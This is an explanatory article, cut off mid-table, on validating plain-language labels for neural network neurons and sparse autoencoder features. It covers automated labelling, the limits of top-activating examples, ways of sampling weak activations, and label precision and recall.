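# Validating feature labels beyond top-activating examples

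## What a feature label is and what it claims

A feature label is a short, plain-language description of what one small part of a neural network detects or does, such as "text in Arabic script" or "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s". Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, attach millions of these labels to parts of language models, because a model's internal state is otherwise a long list of unnamed numbers. Labels let them trace how a model arrives at an answer, watch for a particular concept while the model runs, or change its behaviour by turning one part up or down. Most labels are based on a few dozen texts at most, and validation means checking whether the description also holds for other texts.

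### Neurons and features

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one position in such a list. Its activation is the number at that position for a given token. Researchers say a neuron fires, roughly, when its activation is above zero.

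Labeling individual neurons is difficult because many are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and found one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which no short phrase covers. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives such a neuron several labels instead. For one neuron, these include the "#" that opens a Python comment, code with errors, and unfinished code fragments.

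A toy calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows why training produces such mixtures. The model has one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces loss, so it produces the mixed neuron. Larger models also mix concepts because of what researchers call superposition. They seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, with each concept spread over many neurons.

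A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. It learns to rewrite the model's activations **x** as a sum of a few pieces out of a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **b** is a constant, each **d**ᵢ is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and fᵢ(**x**) is the amount of that direction present on the current token. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, and fᵢ(**x**) is the feature's activation. The SAE's encoder computes this activation by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in **x**, adding a constant, and setting any negative result to zero. Training penalises reconstruction error. It also penalises total feature activation, which keeps nearly every feature at zero on any given token.

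Bricken and colleagues extracted 4,096 features from 512 neurons. One feature, A/1/3450, fires on text in Arabic script. Anyone looking at neurons alone would have missed it, because only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only in one of them. The neuron whose activity tracks the feature most closely fires on a mix of non-English languages.

Checking a label is much the same problem for neurons and features. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that yields a single number for a given input.

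### From a corpus to a label

The largest SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) was trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and has about 34 million features. People cannot read the texts behind that many features, so language models write most of the labels. This approach follows OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote a label for every neuron in the older model GPT-2 and then scored its own labels.

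Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a later version of the pipeline in detail in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run 10 million tokens through the model and record where each feature fires and how strongly. The choice of corpus affects which features fire. In one large SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9b, 15% of the features never fired on their text, compared with only 1% on a corpus closer to the SAE's training data.

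For each feature, Paulo and colleagues pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, highlight the tokens on which the feature fires, and give the excerpts to an explainer, the language model that writes the label. In their illustration, the excerpts include "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the label covers words of movement or change that often indicate "a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context". Many pipelines pick only top-activating examples, the texts with the highest activation in the corpus, which leaves out the rest of the feature's activity. Others add texts on which the feature does not fire. The prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, contains ten documents on which the feature fires and ten on which it does not.

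In the last step, a language model called the scorer is given the label and a set of excerpts, but not the activations, and predicts from the label which excerpts activate the feature. These excerpts should be held out from the explainer, because otherwise a label that merely summarises the examples it was written from would pass. Writing labels for a million features this way costs about $200.

For A/1/3450 the procedure would presumably return something like "text in Arabic script", but the label also depends on the prompt. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a common variant in which the explainer has to complete the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find". This wording presupposes that the unit has one main function and that this function is to find something in the input. Such a prompt is therefore very unlikely to produce a label about what the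 unit makes the model write next.

### Three claims in one label

A label is best read as a hypothesis, and the trouble is that the same few words can express several. For Oikarinen and colleagues a label should approximate, in terms a person can follow, the function from input to activation. Templeton and colleagues also want the label to predict what happens when someone changes the activation. Between them, these aims contain at least three claims:

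- The unit fires on all inputs of this kind and on no others.
- The unit fires more strongly the better the input fits the label.
- The unit makes the model behave in the way the label describes.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) formalize the all-and-only claim in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. If S is the set of strings that the label picks out, the claim is that, for every string q in the test set, the activation a(q) is above zero if and only if q belongs to S.

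If the label "text in Arabic script" means that A/1/3450 fires on all Arabic script and nothing else, the label is false. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That is about 600 times its base rate, but the other 19% of active tokens fall outside the label. The feature also doesn't fire on all Arabic script. In a random sample, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where a different Arabic-script feature fired instead. And when the model splits one Arabic character into two tokens, A/1/3450 typically fires only on the second. A test that checks whether the feature fires somewhere in a passage would not detect these gaps, while a token-by-token test would count each one as an error.

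The claim about strength has better support. Among tokens on which the feature is barely active, 25% are in Arabic script, compared with 98% of tokens with an activation above 5, so a strong activation is much better evidence of Arabic than a weak one. These figures do not show that more typical Arabic passages get higher activations, and it is not obvious what "more typical" would mean for a yes-or-no property like script. The meaning is clearer for other labels. Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker ones on other San Francisco landmarks. They suggest that strength may track the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is to it, but they also allow that the weak activations may be noise from an imperfect SAE.

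Testing the claim about behaviour requires intervening on the feature. When Bricken and colleagues set A/1/3450 to zero while the model read Arabic text, the model got worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. They also gave the model the numbers one to ten and held the feature at its highest observed value, and the continuations fit the Arabic-script label. The label is therefore right about behaviour and loosely right about strength, but wrong if it claims that the feature fires on all Arabic script and nothing else.

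Other units could get the same label with the pattern reversed. One might fire on every Arabic token and on nothing else, but most strongly at the start of a word. The all-and-only claim would be true of it, but the claim about strength would be false. Boggust and colleagues found something similar when they asked people to write texts that would activate a feature labelled "days of the week". Many wrote a single word such as "Monday", which fits the label but barely activated the feature, which fires strongly on weekdays inside full sentences.

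A unit could detect Arabic script perfectly even if the later layers make no use of it. Both claims about the input could then be true, but the claim about behaviour would be false. SAE training allows this because the SAE learns only from activations and could pick up structure that the model never uses. A unit could also fire on English phrases like "the Arabic word for bread is" and make the model switch scripts. The label would then describe the unit's effect well but its inputs badly.

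We should expect such mismatches because of how an SAE is built. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that a feature has two sets of weights. The encoder weights read from the model's state and decide whether the feature fires, and the decoder weights, the direction **d**ᵢ, write back into that state. A label drawn from activating texts describes only what the encoder responds to, while interventions work through the decoder. The common form of steering, as described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), replaces the hidden state **h** with **h** + α**d**, where α is the steering strength.

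Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found both kinds of mismatch in Gemma 2 models. One feature fires strongly on the word "primary", but a moderate push does not make the model write about anything primary. A hard push makes it repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Whether that effect supports the label depends on whether the label claims that the model will write the word or that it will continue as though it had just read it. Another feature turns the text towards hair, although "hair" and its variants are not among the tokens that activate it most. Few features scored high on both input and output, probably in part because the scores compare short lists of tokens and would miss a feature with a more abstract role.

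Sometimes what activates a feature and what it does to the model's output make sense only together. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and pushes the model towards the concept of war. The labels "business competition" and "war" are each half right, because the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

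### What the wording leaves open

After choosing one of the three claims, a researcher still has to decide what the label's words cover, because measuring the feature can't settle what they mean. Suppose the label for A/1/3450 were just "Arabic". The feature also fires on Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script. Those activations support the label if "Arabic" means the script, but count against it if "Arabic" means the language.

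Huang and colleagues found this problem throughout the labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Many have the form "X, specifically Y", such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should also fire on question marks. Suppose the neuron fires only on periods, and a tester tries ten sentences that end in a period and ten that end in a question mark. The label gets a perfect score if it means only periods, since the neuron fires on all ten sentences that fit, but a score of one half if it means any sentence-ending punctuation, since all twenty then fit.

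More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", which is even harder to interpret precisely. Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Two people could discuss the phrase and agree on a meaning, but someone reading a finished label has nobody to ask. Huang and colleagues sensibly left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, so their error rates describe only the cases where the wording was clear.

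This ambiguity misleads people. One label in Boggust and colleagues' study described mentions of time, "specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format". A participant took it to cover evening times in general and omitted the "p.m." that the feature needs. A label can also be too vague. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, describe a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" whose label was simply "belt". A language model that writes test sentences from that one word will seldom produce the idiom. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) addresses this problem with a prompt that instructs the judging model to be conservative about labels such as "things" and "important words".

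Huang and colleagues considered limiting explainers to a stricter subset of English. But they argue that readers would then need training to interpret the labels, and at that point it may be better to use a language with exact rules, such as a programming language. They acknowledge that this would mean giving up considerable advantages. People can read an English label without first learning a notation, and English is so expressive partly because its vagueness lets a small number of words cover many situations.

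Boggust and colleagues write labels in a notation instead of English. It has one element for an exact string, one for all the forms of a word and one for a category of meaning, and the explainer can combine them or tie them to a context. The resulting labels were about as accurate as English ones and shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two English methods. They were also more stable, since the explainer produced an identical label from different samples of the same feature's examples 33.6% of the time, against 12.2% and 0% for the English methods. In a study of 24 people who received very little instruction, the notation did as well as English or better on 9 of 12 features. Boggust and colleagues take this as evidence that the notation doesn't require special training, though all the participants were AI experts.

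The notation is still somewhat vague. For example, the category "musician" describes a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians, but a reader could wrongly infer that "guitarist" would activate it too. For the weekday feature, the wordier English label mentioned specific events, which led people to write longer phrases that activated the feature more. The notation also doesn't help much with a highly polysemantic unit, because the label becomes a long list of unrelated alternatives.

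*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) uses Python programs as labels for attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the others. A language model writes a program that predicts a head's attention pattern from the text alone. The program's predictions are unambiguous, and it can replace the head in the running model. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16% on average. In one of the models, however, deleting those heads did no more harm than replacing them, so part of that success comes from heads that hardly mattered. Attention patterns also suit code unusually well, because many follow position or grammar. Templeton and colleagues report features for concepts like sarcasm, and a program that recognised sarcasm would probably have to call another language model,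 which would make the label vague again.

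## What the strongest examples leave out, and how to sample the rest

A label can be clearly worded and convincing but still wrong if the texts behind it are unrepresentative. Top-activating examples can be unrepresentative because they come from whichever corpus the researcher used, or because they include only the feature's strongest activations.

### One neuron, three apparent meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed the effect of changing the corpus. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT turns each sentence into 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron.

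In the Quora questions, the sentences that most activate neuron 221 are about what a song means, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering passages, the top sentences open with a date and describe a historical event. In the novels, they describe someone taking an object out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who saw only one of these lists could label the neuron confidently, but each list would lead to an unrelated label.

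Pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences and recorded any pattern they saw, as a test of whether neuron 221 was unusual. They read the top sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons and for 33 random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 numbers. They also read 29 sets of randomly picked sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators in a pair found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences.

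The 14% means that people do not simply see patterns in any ten sentences. The 82% is more troubling because the strongest examples for an arbitrary mixture of 768 numbers looked as meaningful as a neuron's, though nobody expects such a mixture to stand for a concept. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit encodes that pattern. Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

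Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the corpora. A simple classifier can use a sentence's 768 numbers to identify its corpus with high accuracy. Each corpus therefore fills its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction, and the patterns they show, differ between corpora. The researchers also point out that BERT places similar sentences close together, which explains why patterns appear at all. The ten sentences furthest along a direction tend to be neighbours, and neighbours share a topic whether or not the direction has anything to do with it.

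They tested this by comparing the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from each of those sentences to its nearest neighbours in the full space. A score for the overlap between the two sets of distances averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not (p = 0.0004). The annotators were another source of error, since the number of patterns they recorded per direction ranged from 0.56 to 1.6, depending on the annotator.

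The illusion persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most unusual 10% of sentences, so a few unusual sentences can't be its only cause. In the Quora corpus, the most unusual 1% do account for 48% of all top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is a top example for 56 neurons.

They got a more encouraging result when they looked at the whole activation range. They sorted each corpus into five equal bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each band. If a token becomes steadily more or less frequent from one band to the next, the neuron plausibly tracks something connected with it. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs had such a trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% had one in all four corpora, though chance alone would produce far fewer. So some neurons do track something general,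 but most of what they found about a neuron in one corpus holds only for that corpus.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" recommends testing every hypothesis on several datasets. This advice also applies to SAE features, because a feature's top examples also depend on what the corpus contains. The paper's percentages probably don't apply to features, since SAE features are inactive on most text, whereas BERT's neurons take some value on every sentence.

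### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Adding corpora does nothing about the other problem, because the strongest examples in each corpus are still only the strongest. Templeton and colleagues examined the rest of the range for a few features of Claude 3 Sonnet, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They took about 1,000 activations of the feature from the SAE's training data and had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the label fit each one:

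| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole context, compared with ordinary internet text |
| 1 | It is related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted tokens |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted tokens, or related to the context near them |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the activating text |

Claude 3 Opus judged the strongest activations highly consistent with the label. The grades drop as activation weakens and the texts shift from the bridge to similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions. A feature for transit infrastructure drifts further: it fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, but its weak activations include mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues chose these features because their meanings were straightforward to grade,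 so a typical feature may well get lower grades.

The published plot also shows how many activations there are at each strength, and most are weak. A critic objected that, by Anthropic's own grades, the median text on which the feature fires is "irrelevant" to the Golden Gate Bridge. On this view, the label describes the feature's strongest activations. The critic added that the rest of the evidence also focused on extremes. The steering test, for example, held the feature at ten times its maximum.

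Templeton and colleagues do not dispute that the label fits weak activations less well. They doubt that it matters much.

### Do weak activations matter?

Their main argument is that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. In a one-layer model, this is nearly a mathematical fact. The feature adds its activation times a fixed direction to the model's state, and the model does little more than rescale that sum before computing the output scores, so doubling the activation roughly doubles the effect. In a deep model, later layers can amplify a small signal or suppress a large one, so the argument is only a rule of thumb.

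If the argument is right, setting all activations below some threshold to zero should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. Templeton and colleagues report a related finding, that rounding weak activations to zero can make a feature more specific without substantially increasing the SAE's reconstruction error. This gives the argument some support, but reconstruction error measures how well the SAE copies the model's state, and later layers might still use what the rounding removed.

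There is also a difference between the effect of one weak activation and the effect of all of them together. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured the total for an image classifier, ResNet-50. They switched off one neuron at a time and recorded, for each image x, the neuron's impact I(x), which averages the change in accuracy and the change in loss, each as a fraction of the model's total. They then sorted the N images from highest to lowest activation and computed the share of total impact that falls on the top fraction β:

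$$TI(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N}|I(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}|I(x_j)|}$$

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. The averages over all neurons were as follows:

| Images, strongest first | Share of the neuron's impact |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.258% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.522% |
| Top 2% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 77.46% |

Each of the 15 strongest images matters almost nine times as much as an average image, as Templeton and colleagues would expect. Yet together these images account for about a quarter of one percent of the neuron's impact, and one well-known labelling method for vision neurons uses exactly 15 images. An SAE feature's impact would presumably be less evenly spread, because the feature has no effect on the many texts where it is inactive. The table still shows how strong activations can matter more even though most of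 the effect lies elsewhere.

On two short prompts, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a correlation of only 0.12 between how active a feature was and how much removing it changed the output. This correlation compares different features with one another, and a feature can be very active but have little to do with the next word. It isn't evidence against the argument, because it doesn't show whether the bridge feature matters more when it is more active.

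Weak activations could also matter when tracing how a model computes something. Suppose a later feature fires when the combined activation of the bridge feature and a positive-sentiment feature is high enough. The bridge label helps explain why the later feature fires when the bridge feature is strong, but not when a weak activation on unrelated text pushes the total over the threshold.

### What the weak activations could be

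Templeton and colleagues give several possible explanations for weak activations, including low confidence, related ideas and SAE error. These lead to different predictions, so researchers can test them.

If activation reflects confidence that a text refers to the Golden Gate Bridge, weakly activating texts should be ambiguous, such as a story set in California that mentions "the bridge". These texts should refer to the Golden Gate Bridge more often than ordinary text does, and the proportion that do should increase with activation. Adding a phrase that makes the reference to the Golden Gate Bridge clear should raise the activation.

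If the feature instead fires weakly on related ideas, a text that is unmistakably about Alcatraz should still activate it weakly, and making the text clearer should not strengthen the activation. The weak examples should also have enough in common to fit a broader label, such as "San Francisco landmarks and famous bridges". *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that behaves this way. Its strongest activations concern nuclear weapons, and its weaker ones seem to concern international conflict in general, such as sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq. Another feature in the paper activates most strongly on the Space Shuttle, but only some of its weaker activations concern spacecraft.

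In the second case, the leftover examples may be errors of the dictionary. If the SAE has failed to separate features cleanly, the weak examples should have nothing in common, and an SAE trained differently on the same model should fire on different ones. Overlap with another feature should produce a more specific pattern, with weak activations wherever that other feature is strong, whatever its topic. Let **w** · **x** be the encoder's weighted sum for the labeled feature. When **x** contains an amount f of the other feature's direction **d**, this adds f(**w** · **d**) to the sum. If **w** · **d** is 0.1 and f is 20, the sum rises by 2, which may be enough to switch the labeled feature on.

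The remaining possibility is that the label is slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations, in which case a different label should fit the whole range. Oikarinen and Weng found a more extreme case in ResNet-50, where neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. No single phrase obviously covers both, and nobody who saw only the top images would guess that the neuron also responds to dogs.

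A low grade alone does not distinguish between these accounts. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, related ideas would produce grades of 1 and 2, but grades of 0 are harder to explain that way. The next step would be to read the texts graded 0 without the label in mind and look for anything they share.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built around a similar procedure. Users look for a pattern in a feature's examples before comparing it with the labels. If they find no coherent pattern, they record "noisy activation" and blame the SAE. If the examples share a topic or a piece of a word that the labels omit, they blame the explainer. The tool also shows how far three explainers and three scoring methods agree, and a classifier extends the users' decisions to the rest of a set of 16,384 features. The weakness is that a person, or three language models, may miss a real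 pattern, and a feature with an obscure meaning would then count as noise.

### Choosing which active texts to read

A feature has a separate activation on each token, so before sampling, a researcher has to decide how to combine these into one value for the whole text. A common choice is the highest activation in the text. This ranks a passage with one strong activation above a passage with many moderate ones, and taking the mean could reverse the order.

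The simplest scheme takes the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Reading them is often the quickest way to form a hypothesis about the feature, but they provide no evidence about weaker activations.

If texts are drawn uniformly at random from all those that activate the feature, the label's fit in the sample estimates its fit across all of them. But strong activations are usually rare, so a small sample may contain none.

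Templeton and colleagues supplement their top examples by dividing the range from zero to the maximum activation into intervals of equal width and drawing random examples from each. This shows readers how the feature changes with activation strength, but not how common each strength is, because an interval with 0.4% of the activations gets as much space as one with most of them. The critic of the Golden Gate analysis suggested printing each interval's share next to its examples, which would take almost no effort. Because the intervals' width depends on the maximum, a single outlier also stretches all of them and pushes nearly every other activation into the lowest.

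Quantile sampling ranks the active texts by activation and divides the ranking into groups of equal size, such as deciles. Drawing the same number of texts from each decile ensures that the sample covers every part of the ranking. The sample's average fit still estimates the fit across all active texts, usually with less random variation than a plain random sample. The drawback is that the top decile can cover a very wide range of activations.

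Finally, one can weight texts by activation, either by sampling those with stronger activations more often or by weighting their results more heavily afterwards. This estimates what share of the feature's total activation falls on texts that fit the label. If effects are proportional to activation, it also estimates what share of the feature's influence the label accounts for.

An invented example shows how far apart these answers can be. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 texts, and its label fits strong activations perfectly and weak ones badly:

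| Activation | Active texts | Mean activation | Texts that fit the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 700 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 1 to 3 | 200 | 2 | 40% |
| 3 to 6 | 70 | 4.5 | 80% |
| 6 to 10 | 30 | 8 | 100% |

A researcher who reads the 20 strongest texts finds that all of them fit the label. Reading the same number of texts from each band and averaging the rates weights the bands equally and gives (10 + 40 + 80 + 100) / 4 = 57.5%. Across all 1,000 texts, 70 + 80 + 56 + 30 = 236 fit, or 23.6%.

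To get the weighted figure, we multiply the number of texts in each band by their mean activation. This gives 350, 400, 315 and 240 units of activation for the four bands, or 1,305 in total. If fit does not depend on activation strength within a band, the texts that fit the label account for 35 + 160 + 252 + 240 = 687 units, or 52.6% of the total.

Averaging the fit over deciles gives 23.6%, the same as counting texts. The seven weakest deciles each have a fit of 10%, the next two each have 40%, and the top one has 86%. But the top decile combines the 70 texts of the third band with the 30 of the fourth, covering activations from 3 to 10, so its average hides the difference between the third band's good fit and the fourth's perfect fit.

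All of these figures are correct, but they support different claims. The 23.6% is the right figure for a claim about what the feature usually responds to. The 52.6% might suit a claim about the feature's influence, if influence really is proportional to activation. Weak activations can also add up. In this example, the weakest band holds 27% of the total activation and the strongest only 18%, so the weak band would not be negligible even if effect were strictly proportional to activation.

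Someone who wants to use the feature as an alarm can choose a threshold and report the fit above it. With a threshold of 3, the fit is 86%, which may be good enough. But the alarm would miss the 150 of the 236 fitting texts that lie below 3.

Reporting the fit and the number of texts for every band lets readers compute whichever average they need. Without those numbers, the 57.5% is the hardest to interpret, because it depends on where the researcher drew the boundaries between bands.

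### Labels written from the whole range

The same choice arises earlier, when researchers select the examples from which the explainer writes a label. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from the strongest examples, from a random sample of active texts, and from a sample spread over the activation quantiles, using more than 500 features. They tested each label on 200 texts: 100 on which the feature was inactive, and ten from each activation decile.

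They used several scores. In detection, the scorer judges whether a text activates the feature, and in fuzzing, whether the highlighted tokens are the active ones. Embedding scoring skips the judgement and measures how similar the label and the text are once a model has turned both into lists of numbers. On each score, guessing gives about 0.5. The medians were:

| Examples given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
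|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random active texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Spread over quantiles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Labels from the wider samples score slightly higher on fuzzing and detection and slightly lower on embedding. These differences are small compared with the differences between features. With labels from the strongest examples, for instance, the middle half of the features have fuzzing scores from 0.64 to 0.83.

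The medians leave out most of the information in the deciles. Suppose a label fits every text in the top five deciles, but none in the bottom five and none of the silent texts. A scorer using it would classify 150 of the 200 texts correctly and score 0.75. A label that led to the right answer three times out of four at every activation level would also score 0.75.

When Paulo and colleagues separated the results by decile, labels from the strongest examples were better than labels from wider samples at rejecting silent texts but worse at recognising active ones, particularly in the weak deciles. Labels from the wider samples also lost accuracy towards the weak end, but less steeply. The random and quantile samples gave very similar results, so for writing labels, including weaker examples at all apparently matters more than the exact sampling scheme.

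Scoring labels only on strong examples would hide all of this. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scored labels this way for models that process both images and text. Each neuron got one label based on five of its 20 strongest examples and another based on five examples drawn at random from the whole dataset of 23,000 image–text pairs. The test used five other examples from the same top 20 and measured how well activations predicted from each label matched the real ones. The labels from strong examples scored higher for every type of neuron, with 0.240 against 0.149 for neurons that respond to text. The paper concludes that these labels are more accurate, but the test shows this only for the top 20. Many of the random examples may also have barely activated the neuron, which would have left the explainer little to work with.

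Paulo and colleagues give an example of each way a label can go wrong. Given the strongest examples of one feature, the explainer generated a label about the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Given the wider sample, it generated a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The wider label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrow one. The feature evidently responds to similar-looking words, most strongly to "buffer".

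For another feature, the wider sample produced a label about tokens that precede or follow prepositions, articles and words of possession or quantity. It scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing. The label from the strongest examples described food and events involving food, and scored 0.89 on both. The test drew equally from all ten deciles, so a score that high means the food label also fits most of the weak activations. The explainer failed to identify this pattern from the wider sample. A bad label from a wide sample therefore doesn't prove that the feature is incoherent.

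Since either method can fail, it makes sense to write one label from the strongest examples and another from the whole range, then score both by decile and keep the better one. For a single feature, this takes more than ten texts per decile, because with ten the standard error of an accuracy can be as high as 16 percentage points. A drop from 80% to 60% between two deciles could then easily be chance. The curves in Paulo and colleagues' experiment are more reliable because they combine hundreds of features.

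Neither label is adequate for some units, because their meaning changes across the activation range. Research on image models has made the most progress on this problem. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) examined 100 units of the classifier ResNet18 and found that the kinds of concept that best match a unit depend on the width of the activation band considered. As the band widens down from the highest activations, colours become more common among the best matches and scenes become less common. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) addresses such shifts by grouping a neuron's activations into clusters across the whole range and explaining each cluster separately.

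Oikarinen and Weng keep a single label but write it as a weighted sum of concepts, such as w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet. To predict the activation for an image, they multiply each weight by the probability that its concept is present and add the results. They fit the weights to the whole range of activations. A label of this form for neuron 136 can give snow a large weight and dogs a smaller one, which specifies the strength of the response more exactly than an ordinary phrase does. The drawback is that a label can contain up to ten concepts, each with its own weight, and a person or a model still has to estimate how likely each concept is to be present.

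## Measuring whether a label is too broad or too narrow

The texts on which a unit fires can show that its label is too narrow, but not that it is too broad. Some of these texts will not fit the label if it leaves out something the unit responds to. But they may all fit a label that also covers texts on which the unit does not fire. To find out whether a label is too broad, a researcher has to start from texts that fit it and check whether the unit fires on them.

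### Label recall and label precision

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, gave an example of both errors in a 2024 blog post. A feature fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and the label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

To measure these errors, we can sort all the texts in a corpus (or all its tokens) into four groups and count them:

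| | Label fits | Label does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit active | A | B |
| Unit silent | C | D |

$$\text{label recall}=\frac{A}{A+B}\qquad\qquad\text{label precision}=\frac{A}{A+C}$$

Label recall is the share of texts activating the unit that the label fits. Label precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the unit. A label that is too broad has high recall and low precision, while one that is too narrow has low recall and high precision. A label can also be too broad and too narrow at once. For example, "Text in the Arabic language" would miss the Farsi and Urdu on which A/1/3450 fires, and it would cover the "al-" prefixes on which that feature does not fire.

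Oikarinen and colleagues point out that in many familiar problems with labels, the label is either too narrow or too broad. A label is too narrow if it gives only one meaning of a polysemantic unit, and too broad if it leaves out a context the unit depends on, such as "bird" for a unit that responds only to birds in flight.

Both rates depend on what counts as active. For an SAE feature, the natural choice is any activation above zero. Many neurons are rarely at exactly zero, so researchers often count only the strongest few percent of activations. A stricter threshold often raises label recall. For A/1/3450, recall rises from 81% to 98% if only activations above 5 count. The stricter threshold also reclassifies weakly active texts as silent, so label precision can only fall or stay the same.

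### Conflicting names

Papers differ in which rate they call precision and which they call recall. Oikarinen and colleagues trace the confusion to an arbitrary choice between treating the label as a prediction of when the unit fires and treating the unit as a detector of whatever the label describes. Switching views swaps B and C in the table, so recall in one view is precision in the other.

"Sensitivity" is the most confusing term. Bricken and colleagues call a feature sensitive if it is usually active when the context its label describes is present, which is label precision. Paulo and colleagues use the word for the share of active texts that a scorer recognises from the label, which is label recall. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) use it for how often a feature fires on new texts that resemble its activating examples, which is similar to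 label precision but does not require a label.

| Source | Term | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues | Specificity | Label recall, A/(A+B) |
| Bricken and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues | Sensitivity | Label precision, A/(A+C) |
| Paulo and colleagues | Sensitivity | Label recall, A/(A+B) |
| Paulo and colleagues | Specificity | Share of silent texts correctly rejected, D/(C+D) |
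| Tian and colleagues | Feature sensitivity | Same direction as label precision, but with no label |

These differences can reverse the meaning of a result. In Paulo and colleagues' terms, labels written from the strongest examples have higher specificity and lower sensitivity. A reader used to Anthropic's terms would conclude that these labels fit more of the feature's active texts, when they fit fewer.

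### Scoring both errors at once

A metric that measures only one of the rates will favour the wrong labels. Oikarinen and colleagues show this with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so the correct label is "pet". They score four labels by recall, precision and intersection over union (IoU), which is A/(A+B+C), the overlap between the active and the fitting images as a share of all images in either group:

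| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
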